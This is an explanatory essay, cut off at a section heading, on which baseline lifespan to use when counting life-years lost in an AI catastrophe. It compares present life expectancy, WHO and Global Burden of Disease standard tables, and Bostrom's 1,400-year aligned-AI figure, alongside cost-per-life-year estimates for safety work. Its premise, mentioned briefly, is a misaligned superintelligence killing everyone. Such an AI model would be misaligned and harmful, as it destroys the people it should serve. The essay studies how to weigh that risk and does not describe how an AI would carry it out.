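# Which lifespan to count as lost when AI kills people: present life expectancy or the longer life aligned AI might bring

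## The question and the quantities involved

Years of life lost measures harm when a count of deaths leaves too much out. It requires an estimate of how long the victims would otherwise have lived. Life expectancy tables make this fairly easy for an earthquake. It is much harder for a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence, because the technology that killed people might otherwise have greatly extended their lives. Some researchers fear that a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human, could kill everyone on Earth if its aims turned out wrong. An aligned superintelligence, meaning one that does what people want, might instead cure most diseases and halt ageing.

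A 33-year-old woman who dies with everyone else in an AI catastrophe would otherwise have had about 40 years left at today's death rates. If the same technology had gone well, she might have had centuries. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) puts the average at around 1,400 years, assuming medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Her loss could therefore be counted as 40 years, 1,400 years, or something in between. More facts about how she died would not settle which, because the answers differ only in the life they compare with the one she had.

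### Life-years, hazards and baselines

A life-year is one year lived by one person. Ten people who each live another 30 years live 300 life-years between them.

A death toll has the advantage of requiring no assumption about how long anyone would have lived. But unless medicine changes a great deal, everyone now alive will eventually die, and a death toll alone cannot distinguish a catastrophe next year from the ordinary deaths of the same people over the coming century. Counting life-years captures the difference in when they die, but it assumes that death harms people by depriving them of good years, which some philosophers dispute.

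The mortality hazard is a person's chance of dying in a given year. It is low in early adulthood and rises steeply in old age. If it stayed constant, life expectancy would be one divided by the hazard, so a yearly chance of 1 in 40 would give 40 years, and 1 in 1,000 would give 1,000 years. At a constant hazard *h*, the chance of surviving *t* years is about e^(−*ht*), and adding that up over all future years gives 1/*h*. Individual lifespans would vary widely around this average. Half of people would die before reaching about 70 per cent of it, and more than a third would outlive it.

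Published life expectancies are based on observed death rates, which rise with age, but they also involve an assumption. Our World in Data's *Life expectancy at 15* defines period life expectancy as the average remaining lifespan of an imagined group of people who experience one particular year's death rates at every later age. This summarises present mortality, so using it as a forecast assumes that medicine will not improve.

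The lifespan baseline is the number of years a victim is assumed to have had left if the catastrophe had not killed her. Years lost are the amount by which her actual remaining life falls short of that baseline. The 1,400-year baseline applies to a future, here called the success case, in which people build advanced AI, no catastrophe follows, and those now living live much longer.

### Why the baseline matters most for people now alive

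How much the choice of baseline matters depends on whom one counts. Bostrom distinguishes a person-affecting perspective, which considers the interests of existing people, from an impersonal one, which also considers all the future generations that might exist. The best-known impersonal position is the total view. Lewis (2018) sketches it in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* as the view that creating a person who lives 50 happy years is just as good as adding 50 happy years to an existing person's life.

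On the total view, the baseline hardly matters. Suppose the human population would have stayed at 8.2 billion for another 100,000 years. Extinction would then mean the loss of 820 trillion life-years, whether people live 80 years each or 1,400, because if people live longer, fewer of them make up the same total. Longer lives might let the population grow, but even 1,400 additional years for each of 8.2 billion people would raise the total by only 1.4 per cent.

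A person-affecting view excludes those future generations or gives them far less weight. If only the years of people already alive count, the loss is proportional to the baseline, so a baseline 35 times as long makes the loss 35 times as large.

Person-affecting views differ about which people count. Some count only people who exist now. Others count anyone who will exist whatever we choose, so in Lewis's example, planting a bomb with a thousand-year timer still does person-affecting harm. The choice between these views affects how much precautions against distant catastrophes are worth, but both count the same victims for a catastrophe tomorrow.

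Bostrom treats the person-affecting view as one of several perspectives. In the opening note to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had also planned an impersonal analysis but left it out because the text was getting too long. He also warns that an all-things-considered judgement would have to weigh other important factors.

### The basic sum

The calculation takes one line:

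years lost = (lifespan baseline − years actually lived after the event) × number of victims

If everyone dies at once, nobody lives any years after the event, so the total loss is the baseline times the population. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) put the world's population at 8.2 billion in 2024. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026), which uses a slightly lower count, projected the same figure for July 2026. At 40 years each, 8.2 billion people lose about 330 billion life-years. At 1,400 years each, they lose about 11.5 trillion, or 35 times as many.

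Forty years is a rounded world average, and the number of years a person has left varies a good deal with age and country. Lewis did the same calculation for 7.6 billion people with 32.5 years left each and got 247 billion life-years. That is a quarter less than 330 billion, partly because the population was smaller, but the difference is small compared with a factor of 35.

If each death is counted as 1,400 lost years, a disaster that killed about 234 million people, or one person in 35, would account for as many lost life-years as human extinction would if each death were counted as 40 lost years.

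The middle term of the formula matters when victims do not die immediately. If an AI catastrophe ruins agriculture and the average victim survives for ten years before dying of the consequences, each victim loses 30 years against a baseline of 40, and the total falls by a quarter, to about 250 billion life-years. The delay makes little difference against a baseline of 1,400 years, because each victim still loses 1,390 and the total falls by less than one per cent. The ratio between the two totals therefore rises from 35 to about 46.

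Bostrom's simplest models explicitly assume that every year of life has the same value, so a life of 1,400 years is worth exactly 35 times a life of 40. He notes that most people's preferences probably don't work like that. They would want ten extra years more if they otherwise had 30 than if they otherwise had 1,390, and few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. These preferences reduce the relative value of the longer life, but better quality of life would increase it if a successful transition to advanced AI made life better as well as longer. The totals of 330 billion and 11.5 trillion count only years and include neither adjustment.

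### Three uses of the number

People want a figure for years lost for at least three purposes. One is to describe a finished event and the others are to weigh possible futures, so they can call for different comparisons. A figure calculated for one purpose can therefore mislead when used for another.

The first purpose is to state how bad a catastrophe would be. For this, the figure most needs to be comparable with figures for other disasters. A nuclear war that killed everyone would kill as many people as an AI catastrophe that killed everyone. An analyst who counts 40 years lost for each victim of the war and 1,400 for each victim of the AI makes the AI catastrophe 35 times worse purely by switching baselines. There may be a reason to switch, but the analyst has to give it.

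The second use is to estimate the benefit of work that makes a catastrophe less likely, by multiplying the years at stake by the reduction in probability. Lowering the chance of everyone's immediate death by one percentage point saves 3.3 billion life-years in expectation on the short baseline and 115 billion on the long one. Lewis used a calculation of this kind to estimate the cost of saving a life-year. He assumed a 1 per cent chance of extinction over the century, spread evenly across the years, and a project costing a billion dollars a year that would reduce that chance to 0.99 per cent. His model gave a mean cost of about $9,200, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000. He thought this was worse value than the best global health programmes but better than marginal healthcare spending in rich countries.

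In a model like that, remaining lifespan is a multiplier. With 1,400 years in place of 32.5, the mean cost drops 43-fold, to a little over $200 per life-year, and work on extinction risk starts to look competitive with global health. It looks competitive only if we don't also credit 1,400 years to a child saved by a malaria programme, and it is not obvious why we shouldn't. Lewis left very long lives out of the estimate and mentioned them among the further benefits that survivors might enjoy.

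For the second use, the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from spending. He models the existential risk from AI, roughly the risk that it wipes out humanity, as economists modelled the risk of death in the Covid-19 pandemic. With a mortality rate of around 0.3 per cent, people cut back their activity so sharply that the United States and many other economies lost nearly 4 per cent of GDP. Jones grants that the analogy has many limitations but uses it as a benchmark for what people will give up to avoid a risk of dying. This approach also depends on a baseline, though less visibly, since what people will give up to stay alive presumably depends on how much life they think they have left.

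The third use is to decide whether to build the technology at all. In Bostrom's simplest version of the choice, people either never launch superintelligence or launch it immediately and accept some chance that everyone dies. They keep 40 years of life if they never launch and get 1,400 if they launch and survive, so the calculation needs both figures. The longer life made the catastrophe look worse in the first two uses, but here it counts in favour of taking the risk.

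Jones has found something similar with a much smaller extension of life. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, quotes him on a model in which AI halves mortality, so that people might live to 200. The existential risk they would accept in return rises from 4 per cent to 25 per cent or more. The result does not depend on anyone living for a thousand years, so it is relevant even to readers who find Bostrom's figure too speculative to take seriously.

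### Five answers

There are five main ways to choose what the victims' lives should be compared with:

- Present life expectancy, the status-quo baseline, gives each victim the years that she could expect under today's mortality, about 40 for the average living person.
- A standard-lifespan baseline applies one fixed schedule of remaining years by age to every death, whatever the victim's own prospects were.
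- The aligned-AI baseline gives each victim the life that she could have expected if advanced AI had arrived, done what people want and ended death from ageing, which is 1,400 years in the most cited calculation.
- A probability-weighted baseline averages the possible remaining lifespans, each weighted by its probability given that no catastrophe occurs, so that a one-in-ten chance of 1,400 years and a nine-in-ten chance of 40 come to 176.
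- The remaining approach fixes no baseline in advance and compares the lives that people could expect under each of the options that a decision-maker actually has.

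## Counting against present life expectancy

Analysts who add up what living people would lose in an extinction have usually counted about 40 years each, or somewhat fewer. Bostrom gets 40 by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a global life expectancy at birth of roughly 73, and rounding. This method is approximate because life expectancy at birth includes people who die young. A woman who has reached 60 can expect to live well past 73, and people already older than 73 still have years left. Averaging the remaining years of everyone now alive would probably give a few years more than 40, which is a small difference compared with the gap between 40 years and 1,400.

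### The case for today's death rates

The status-quo baseline uses recorded deaths, so nobody has to guess what medicine will be able to do in 2060 or whether a superintelligence could halt ageing. People who disagree about AI can still agree on how many more years a 33-year-old can expect to live at present death rates, and can argue instead about other matters, such as how likely the catastrophe is.

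The same 40 years also apply to every other way in which everyone might die. Analysts of extreme risks commonly multiply a standard value for one life by the number of people in danger, whatever the danger. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the fear that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth, does this with $5 million per life and the whole human population. With today's 8.2 billion people, the total is $41 quadrillion. The study also cites a value of about $129,000 for one additional year of life, from research on kidney dialysis. Dividing $5 million by $129,000 gives just under 39 years. The two values have separate origins, so the close match with 40 is partly luck, but the $5 million is clearly a value for the years an ordinary person has left.

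Counting present life expectancy also has a political advantage. If AI safety spending is justified when each death counts as 40 lost years, a government can defend it without persuading voters that anyone will live to 1,000, or even that AI will do any good. Someone who thinks aligned superintelligence is a fantasy, but that a badly made AI system could still help to kill billions, can accept every step of the argument.

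### Estimates in life-years

Gregory Lewis wrote *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* in 2018 because, as far as he knew, nobody had worked out what preventing extinction was worth if only existing people counted, though commenters pointed him to a couple of earlier attempts. He calculated that each person would lose 32.5 years of life by subtracting a mean age of 38 from a life expectancy of 70.5. He assumed a 1 per cent risk of extinction over the century, or 1 in 10,000 a year. He also assumed, based on work on biological risks, that spending a billion dollars a year would remove a hundredth of that risk.

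A one-in-a-million cut in the risk saves an expected 247,000 of Lewis's total of 247 billion life-years for each year's billion dollars. His model uses ranges of values instead and gives about 330,000. That works out to roughly $3,000 per life-year, yet he reports a mean cost of $9,200. The mean is probably higher because the money achieves almost nothing in a few runs, which makes the cost per life-year in those runs enormous. Lewis says that other choices of distribution could shift the mean by a factor of two or so. He calls the result the "face value" of reducing the risk because it leaves out very long lives.

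The comments under his essay contain two comparable calculations. One commenter had helped to build a model at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes evidence-based giving. In that model, each death was a loss of 25 quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which count a year of poor health as less than a year of good health. With 9.8 billion people in 2050, the total loss was 245 billion QALYs, almost the same as Lewis's figure. The estimated cost of saving a QALY was about £2, though the commenter thought in retrospect that the true cost should be at least ten or a hundred times higher.

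Another commenter quoted a calculation from the year before. It assumed that AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone within 50 years, and that an extra billion dollars of safety research would cut that chance from 10% to 9.9%. With 8 billion people alive, the research would save 8 million lives in expectation, at $125 each, compared with $3,000 to $7,000 or more per life for the Against Malaria Foundation. The commenter added that this was "before considering any upside" from longer or better lives if AI went well.

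At 40 years per life, $125 per life is about $3 per life-year, roughly 3,000 times less than Lewis's mean. Both estimates use ordinary lifespans, so nearly all of the gap comes from the size of the risk and how much of it a billion dollars can remove, not from the baseline. Disagreement about those two inputs was therefore far larger than the factor of 35 between baselines. The estimates date from 2017 and 2018, and their probabilities and prices should not be treated as current.

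*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, uses much the same baseline. The low estimate gives each of 8.3 billion people another 40 years, for a total of 332 billion years. The middle estimate starts from 42.7 years, adds about 15 for rising life expectancy and rounds up to 60. The author also planned a high estimate, in which life extension lets everyone live until the heat death of the universe in 10^100 years, but dropped it because the calculator couldn't handle the sum. The post considers no lifespans between the middle and high estimates, such as 1,400 years.

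In the low estimate, extinction comes 30 years from now. If everyone alive today has exactly 40 years left, each person loses only the last ten, and the total loss drops from 332 billion life-years to 83 billion. Remaining lifespans actually vary, so a child of five would lose far more than ten years and many older people would already have died. If remaining lifespans were spread evenly between 0 and 80 years, the average loss would be nearly 16 years. Either way, on the status-quo baseline, the loss to people now alive shrinks quickly the later the catastrophe comes, because more of them would have died by then anyway.

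A researcher saves one life with a year of work on the low estimate and with about five minutes of work on the middle one. Only a small part of that difference comes from the assumed lifespans. The life-years at stake rise about sixfold between the two estimates, partly because the middle one assumes an earlier extinction and includes people not yet born. The assumed effect of the research rises 250-fold, from a 1 per cent chance of cutting the risk by 1 per cent to an even chance of cutting it by 5 per cent.

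### Estimates in dollars

Economists reach similar conclusions without explicitly counting years. They use the value of a statistical life, which is what people will pay to avoid small risks of death, scaled up to one expected death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to avert one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

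American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, and Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies that figure to AI. It implies that the average American should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 per cent risk of dying. That is more than annual GDP per person, which is about $85,000, but the payment protects all of a person's remaining life, which Jones puts at perhaps 40 years or more, and people could spread it over the decade or two before the danger arrives. He suggests that spending 5 to 10 per cent of income a year could be appropriate, before accounting for how effectively the money reduces the risk.

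Jones models a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live and supposes that the danger comes in ten years. The person will then have 30 years left, so Jones lowers the value of the life from $10 million to $7.5 million. Discounted for the delay, that is about 120 times average annual consumption. If the risk is 1 per cent and spending could remove half of it, removing that half is worth 60 per cent of one year's GDP. In the full model, which allows for diminishing returns, the best level of spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for a decade.

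If the value of a life is proportional to its remaining years, each year is worth $250,000 and 1,400 years would be worth $350 million. Jones's highest value for a life is $15 million, which he chose partly to allow for benefits of AI such as longer lives. That equals 60 years at the same rate, so his range covers a modest improvement in medicine but falls far short of an end to ageing.

Recommended spending, however, rises more slowly than the value placed on each life. Tripling that value from $5 million to $15 million raises spending about two and a half times, from 8.3 to 20.2 per cent of GDP. Spending 15.8 per cent already removes two-thirds of the risk that money can remove, and the rest costs more to remove. Counting a much longer lifespan would matter most where the recommended spending is zero. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The average recommendation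 was 8.1 per cent of GDP, but in a third of the runs the best amount was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. For example, if spending were one-fifth as effective as in his main case, it would not be worthwhile unless each life were worth about five times as much.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make a related argument about nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Lowering its probability this decade by a tenth of a percentage point would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at a high rate, 7 per cent a year for ten years, reduces that to $646 billion. They expect the necessary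 measures, including vaccine research, disease surveillance and AI safety work, to cost less than $400 billion.

Their case relies on ordinary lifespans too. Estimates of the value of a statistical life come mostly from people's behavior, such as how much extra pay they demand for servicing a nuclear reactor or what they spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets. Somebody who buys a smoke alarm is presumably protecting the few decades she expects to live. Nobody has observed what someone who expects to live another thousand years would pay for one.

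In a footnote, Shulman and Thornley also work out the benefit in life-years, and there they make their baseline explicit. Using a projection of the American population and life-expectancy statistics from the US Social Security Administration, they calculate that preventing a catastrophe in 2033 would save 14.6 billion American life-years, or between 40 and 45 years per person. At $100,000 per life-year, and with the same cautious assumptions, the benefit is $412 billion, only just above the cost.

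If only people already alive count, the $412 billion benefit based on life-years no longer exceeds the $400 billion ceiling on costs. Shulman and Thornley estimate that about 80 per cent of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to people alive in 2025, which lowers that benefit to about $330 billion. The benefit based on statistical lives falls to $517 billion, still above the ceiling. Shulman and Thornley regard a risk reduction of half a percentage point as the better estimate, and that would multiply every benefit by five. So safety spending can be justified at 40 years per person, but on the most cautious life-year figures the measures would have to reduce risk by more than the minimum assumed above.

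### What the baseline takes for granted about AI

Forty years is an accurate measure of what victims of an AI catastrophe lost only if, in the world without the catastrophe, either nobody builds advanced AI or somebody does and people keep dying at the present rate.

Present life expectancy works as a baseline for nuclear war, because a world that avoids a war is otherwise much like ours. It is harder to justify for AI, since an AI system that could kill everyone could presumably also do a good deal of medical research. Lifespans might still stay close to present levels, because drugs need trials, hospitals need money, and ageing may be harder to treat than optimists expect. But that is a forecast about medicine, and the main attraction of using present life expectancy was that it required no such forecast.

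The economists who use ordinary lifespans don't seem to believe either alternative. Jones says AI might bring cures for cancer, and calls his $10 million figure conservative because it excludes any benefits from AI. Shulman and Thornley warn that very cautious regulation of technology might deprive people now alive of "technologies that would improve and extend their lives". They list this loss among the burdens of a policy stricter than the one they propose, but don't include the longer, better lives in the benefits of preventing a catastrophe.

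Counting only present life expectancy is prudent when a policy makes AI safer without delaying it. A research grant that lowers the chance of catastrophe doesn't postpone the longer lives aligned AI might bring, so if the grant is worth its cost when each death counts as 40 years lost, it is also worth its cost at 400. A ban or a long delay may also prevent people from living those longer lives, in which case counting only 40 years is no longer cautious. Deciding whether to build AI at all therefore requires comparing the options themselves.

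### A status quo that moves

Even without advanced AI, "status quo" is a misleading name for a young person's future. Ordinary life tables give period life expectancy, which assumes that death rates stay where they are now. A girl who is ten in 2026 will be 80 in 2096, but the table gives her the death rate of today's 80-year-olds. They grew up before many current vaccines and spent middle age without many current heart drugs, while she will have whatever medicine exists at the end of the century.

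Cohort life expectancy is based on real people instead. INED, the French institute for demographic studies, describes it as the average number of years that a whole generation lived, including the effects of medical advances, pandemics and wars. This is much closer to what a baseline ought to measure, but the figure is complete only once everyone in the generation has died, so for living people it has to include a forecast. Period life expectancy avoids that uncertainty by using observed death rates, and anyone choosing between the two must decide whether that is worth using a number that describes an imaginary person.

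Gains in life expectancy can be large or almost nothing. *All-Cause Mortality and Life Expectancy by Birth Cohort Across US States* compares Americans born in 1900 with those born in 2000. Life expectancy rose by more than 30 years between the two cohorts in some western and north-eastern states, but by less than two years for women in parts of the South.

Recent evidence suggests that life expectancy is rising more slowly in rich countries. S. Jay Olshansky, a public-health researcher at the University of Illinois Chicago, argued in 1990 that life expectancy was approaching a ceiling of around 85, according to the university's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*. In 2024, he and his colleagues published a study in *Nature Aging* using data from 1990 to 2019 for countries where people live unusually long. Farrelly (2024), in *Nature Aging Analysis on Radical Life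 Extension*, quotes their findings that improvements in life expectancy had slowed since 1990 and that survival to 100 was unlikely to exceed 15 per cent for women and 5 per cent for men. The researchers judged radical life extension implausible this century unless medicine could markedly slow ageing.

Olshansky and his colleagues concede, in a passage that Fight Aging! reproduces in *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century*, that nobody can test the effect of treatments that do not yet exist, and that any numerical estimate of it is hard to justify. Their data are good evidence of where present trends lead, but offer little evidence of what a treatment for ageing would do.

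Other studies find the same slowdown with different methods. *Changing life expectancy in European countries 1990–2021* reports that improvement slowed after 2011 in every country examined except Norway, and that progress against heart disease and cancer had weakened in many of them. Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, used several methods to forecast life expectancy for people born between 1939 and 2000 in high-income countries. They expect life expectancy to rise substantially more slowly from one generation to the next than it did for earlier generations, and think this slowdown is unlikely to reverse even if their forecasts are too pessimistic.

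The slowdown they find in life expectancy at birth, though, overstates the bad news for a 33-year-old. More than half of the slowdown comes from death rates under the age of five. Earlier generations gained years because far fewer small children died, and once few children die, there is little left to gain. A 33-year-old's remaining years depend on death rates in middle and old age.

The same fact counts against the 15 years that the LessWrong estimate adds for medical progress. Those years are based on a 20-year rise in life expectancy over the past 60 years. To the extent that this rise came from saving infants, it can't be repeated for people who are already adults. Without a breakthrough, 15 extra years looks generous for the average living person. The addition is also small compared with the gap in dispute. At 55 years each, 8.2 billion people would lose about 450 billion life-years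 instead of 330 billion, and a life of 1,400 years would still be about 25 times as long.

*Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, published in January 2026, gives reasons to think the slowdown may not last. Life expectancy is still rising in the places where people already live longest, such as Switzerland, northern Italy and parts of Spain. In the 1960s, many experts thought medicine had no large gains left to make, since it had nearly eliminated deaths from infectious disease in rich countries. They were wrong, because prevention and treatment of heart disease improved. Advances against cancer or dementia could bring similar gains. Predicted limits on life expectancy have been wrong before, which is a reason to be wary of confident pessimism, but past breakthroughs of this kind added years or decades to life expectancy, never centuries.

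The average number of years people have left can also fall even as everyone lives longer. Lewis notes that the world's population is ageing as birth rates fall, and that older people have fewer years to lose. He expects this to make preventing extinction somewhat, but not dramatically, less cost-effective for later generations.

A treatment for ageing itself could change the baseline before it saved anyone. Bostrom points out that life expectancy depends on the death rates people will face later, so it rises as soon as such a breakthrough becomes foreseeable. He imagines that we became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years. Waiting 50 years would then carry about as much risk of dying as waiting less than ten years does now. The risk would be roughly that of five years at the present death rate plus 45 years at a tenth of it, which equals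 nine and a half years of present risk.

Bostrom allows that such a treatment might come from ordinary research or narrower AI systems rather than superintelligence, and thinks this more plausible if advanced AI is still several decades away. He doubts that systems just short of human-level AI would lower death rates quickly, since new treatments need long trials and then more time to reach most of the world. He models what would happen if mortality fell but doesn't estimate how likely that is. Without good evidence that a treatment is coming, 40 years remains a reasonable figure for a world without advanced AI, with perhaps a decade more for young people.

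## Counting against one standard lifespan for everyone

Epidemiologists have for decades had to choose a lifespan to measure deaths against, because a count of deaths doesn't show whether a disease kills mostly children or mostly the very old. Two of the best-known sets of health statistics compare each death with a longer life than most of the victims could have expected, and one of them used a lifespan that no country had reached.

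### How the reference table sets the answer

The calculation multiplies the number of deaths at each age by the remaining years of life that a reference table gives someone of that age, then adds the results. *Reflection on modern methods* (Martinez, Soliz and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a table that allows a 72-year-old another 14 years, so a death at 72 counts as 14 years lost. Death registers supply the number of deaths, but the analyst has to choose the table.

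The simplest choice is a cut-off age. With a cut-off of 70, a death at 40 counts as 30 lost years and a death at 72 counts as none. Martinez and colleagues object that no method can justify one cut-off over another, and that a cut-off leaves out older people. A very high one would include nearly everybody. Anand and Reddy (2019), in *The Construction of the DALY*, mention 122 years, the longest life on record. A death at 40 would then count as 82 lost years, though hardly anyone aged 40 has that long left. (A DALY, or disability-adjusted life year, is a year of healthy life lost. The measure adds the years people lose by dying early to an allowance for years lived in poor health, and only the years lost to early death need a baseline.)

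Instead of a cut-off, the analyst can use either the life table of the victim's own country, which applies the status-quo baseline country by country, or one ideal table for every death in the world. Suppose a man dies at 60 in a poor country where men of that age live another 16 years on average (an illustrative figure). The national table counts 16 years lost. The World Health Organization (WHO) standard table, printed in Mathers (2017), *WHO methods and data sources for global burden of disease estimates 2000-2015*, counts 32.65 years for any death at 60, about twice as many.

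Real figures for younger men show a similar gap. At 2016 death rates, South African men aged 40 could expect to live another 27.6 years, according to the WHO data that Anand and Reddy use. For a death at that age, the Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that estimates the health lost to each disease, counted 47.21 years, and WHO's table gives 52.20.

Analysts mostly choose a life table to suit the question they are studying. *Dutch DALYs, current and future burden of disease in the Netherlands* uses the Dutch national table because the study informs Dutch policy, and a national table better reflects what that policy could gain. *The Burden of Disease due to COVID-19 (BoCO-19)*, a protocol for research across parts of Europe and Central Asia, uses the Global Burden of Disease table so that countries can be compared. *Methodological considerations in injury burden of disease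 studies across Europe* found that some studies did not report which table they used, which makes their totals hard to interpret.

### The standards in official use

The World Bank commissioned the first Global Burden of Disease study for its 1993 development report. The study measured deaths in 1990 against roughly the highest national life expectancy then recorded, that of Japanese women. *Quantifying the burden of disease* (Murray, 1994) set out the technical basis, taking the remaining years at each age from a standard model of mortality called West Level 26. Life expectancy at birth was set at 82.5 years for women and 80 for men. The researchers treated those 2.5 years as the biological difference between the sexes and attributed the rest of the observed gap in life expectancy to men's greater social and behavioural risks.

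The 2010 study used the same life table for both sexes. For each age group, the table uses the lowest death rate in any country with more than five million people, a threshold that excluded chance results from small populations. Life expectancy at birth on this table is 86 years.

Mathers reports that some of the experts WHO consulted objected to any standard based on current death rates, because even the lowest rates include preventable deaths. Japanese women had also passed the 2010 standard by 2013, when their life expectancy at birth was 87.1 years. WHO therefore went further and used the highest national life expectancy that the United Nations projected for 2050, which was 91.9 years, for women in Japan and South Korea.

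| Standard | Life expectancy at birth | Basis | Years lost to all deaths in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Burden of Disease 1990 | 82.5 (women), 80 (men) | Highest national life expectancy observed | 1,567 million |
| Global Burden of Disease 2010 | 86.0 | Lowest death rate observed at each age | 1,775 million |
| WHO | 91.9 | Highest national life expectancy projected for 2050 | 2,016 million |

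The last column, from Mathers, applies each standard to the same deaths. The total rises by 29 per cent from the first row to the last, although the ages at death are the same. Older standards remain in use. *Quantifying years of life lost in Australia* notes that Australia's official burden study uses the 2010 table.

The early studies also discounted future years at 3 per cent a year and gave extra weight to years lived in early adulthood, which had a larger effect on the totals. Together, these adjustments reduce the 1,567 million years in the first row to 765 million. The Global Burden of Disease study and WHO later dropped both adjustments, partly because critics saw no reason to value a future healthy year less than a present one.

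For very long lives, discounting matters much more than the choice of table. At 3 per cent a year, 40 years of life have a present value of about 23 years and 1,400 years have a present value of about 33, because years more than a century away count for almost nothing. Discounting therefore reduces the ratio between the two lifespans from 35 to about 1.4. An analyst who follows the original convention could accept everything Bostrom assumes about medicine and still find that the longer baseline increases the loss by less than half.

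### Why a death should count the same everywhere

Murray used one standard for the sake of fairness. In a passage quoted in Schroeder's *Value choices in summary measures of population health*, he compares a woman who dies at 40 in Kigali with a woman who dies at 40 in Paris. On national life tables, the Rwandan woman had fewer years left because of her country's poor health, so her death would add less to the global burden of disease. Murray wanted age and sex to be the only characteristics of a victim, apart from health, that affected the size of the loss.

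Schroeder agrees that it seems perverse to count a death for less because some other health problem would have killed the victim early anyway. But he points out that the common standard rests on a moral judgement. Murray set aside the obvious alternative, measuring the loss by each victim's actual prospects, because he found its results unfair. He never claimed that it gave the wrong number of years.

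The same formula treats all causes of death alike. On WHO's table, a death at age 33 counts as 59.13 years lost whether the cause is malaria, nuclear war or an AI catastrophe, so a common standard rules out switching to 1,400 years for the AI catastrophe alone.

### What a standard overstates

Anand and Hanson (1997), in *Disability-Adjusted Life Years*, criticized supporters of the measure for failing to separate measuring the burden of disease from deciding where to spend money, since the two tasks need different information. Suppose a clinic cures the 60-year-old man in the earlier example. He can expect to gain 16 years, the life expectancy of men his age in his country, because he goes home to the same water supply and distant hospital. Using WHO's table, we would credit the clinic with 32.65 years. The other 17 or so years are a real loss, but no single cure can restore them.

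Anand and Hanson described the total as the "burden of disease and underdevelopment, and not that of disease alone", a phrase Anand and Reddy repeat. WHO accepts the distinction in its guide to choosing health programmes, which Anand and Reddy also quote, and says that measuring what an intervention saves takes a different calculation. AI safety work is an intervention. If it prevents a catastrophe and leaves medicine as it is, the people it saves get about 40 more years each on average, and a standard of nearly 60 years overstates the benefit by almost half.

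The choice of life table can also change which deaths count as the greater loss. Anand and Reddy compare a baby boy who dies of malaria with two men who die at 40. On South Africa's own table for 2016, the baby loses 60.2 years and the two men lose 55.2 between them. On the Global Burden of Disease table for that year, the baby loses 86.6 and the men lose 94.4. A longer standard lifespan increases the years lost proportionately more for deaths in middle age than for deaths in infancy. The 1,400-year baseline is the extreme case. If the yearly risk of death never rises with age, a baby and a 40-year-old can expect the same number of further years, so two deaths always outweigh one, and counting life-years ranks disasters in the same order as counting deaths.

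The years of life lost to malaria can be counted in two ways. Anand and Reddy point out that someone who survives malaria this year might catch it again, whereas in a world without the disease she could not. The years lost to this year's malaria deaths are therefore counted against a life in which malaria remains a danger. Similarly, people who escaped one AI catastrophe might still face another. If the chance of a fatal AI catastrophe stayed at 1 per cent a year, someone who would otherwise have had 1,400 years left could expect only about 93. The longer baseline therefore assumes both that ageing is cured and that the danger from AI passes.

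Another problem with WHO's standard is that it serves as both an ideal and a forecast. Mathers presents it as the longest life that a healthy person could have with good care and no avoidable risks. He also says that a substantial number of people now alive will probably live that long. As a forecast, it shares the weakness of any period life table, since it applies the death rates of one year, 2050, to people of every age. It is probably too high for a man who was 60 in 2017 and may be too low for a girl born that year. As an ideal, it stops at the projection for 2050 for no obvious reason, and Mathers allows that people might eventually live longer.

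### How far the precedent reaches

The official standards show that statisticians sometimes count years lost against a longer life than the victim could actually expect. WHO's table assumes a longer life than even the best national life expectancy at the time. Applied to an AI catastrophe, it would raise the loss for a typical victim aged 33 from 40 years to 59, and the total for 8.2 billion people from 330 billion life-years to about 485 billion. But the 1,400 years that aligned AI might bring is still about 24 times as long as 59.

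None of these standards closes that gap. Women's life expectancy at birth is less than ten years higher in WHO's table than in the 1990 one, and every version used recorded death rates or demographers' projections from them. The standards also all rest on the assumption that people age. In WHO's table, remaining life expectancy is 2.79 years at age 100 and about one year at 105.

A defender of the longer baseline could reply that Bostrom also starts from a recorded death rate, that of healthy 20-year-olds, and that the Global Burden of Disease researchers likewise combined the best rates they could find. But their rate for 80-year-olds came from real 80-year-olds in some country, and nobody has ever seen a population of 80-year-olds die at the rate of 20-year-olds. Mortality records can't settle whether medicine could bring that about, which is the point in dispute.

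The dispute over men's and women's lifespans comes closer to the AI case because it concerned medicine that did not yet exist. The 2010 study justified a single table partly on the grounds that treatments could conceivably equalise the sexes' life expectancy. Anand and Reddy answer that no such treatment exists and that any wait for one would be long and very uncertain. Meanwhile, they argue, the single table understates women's losses relative to men's, since women worldwide outlived men by nearly six years on average in 2012. The same objection applies with far more force to a baseline that adds more than a thousand years, rather than a few, by counting on a treatment nobody has.

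Yet Anand and Reddy also describe a kind of standard that could be much longer. An analyst could compare the lives people have now with the lives their country could achieve within a given period, perhaps through health measures that no country has yet adopted. In their example, Mozambique might be measured against Kenya or Japan, depending on how much it could improve in the time allowed. If aligned AI could end ageing within the lifetimes of people now alive, this kind of standard would include the extra centuries they could live. Its length would then depend entirely on a forecast about AI, and WHO's past use of a projected 92 years would give someone who rejects that forecast no reason to accept 1,400.

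## Counting against the life that aligned AI might offer

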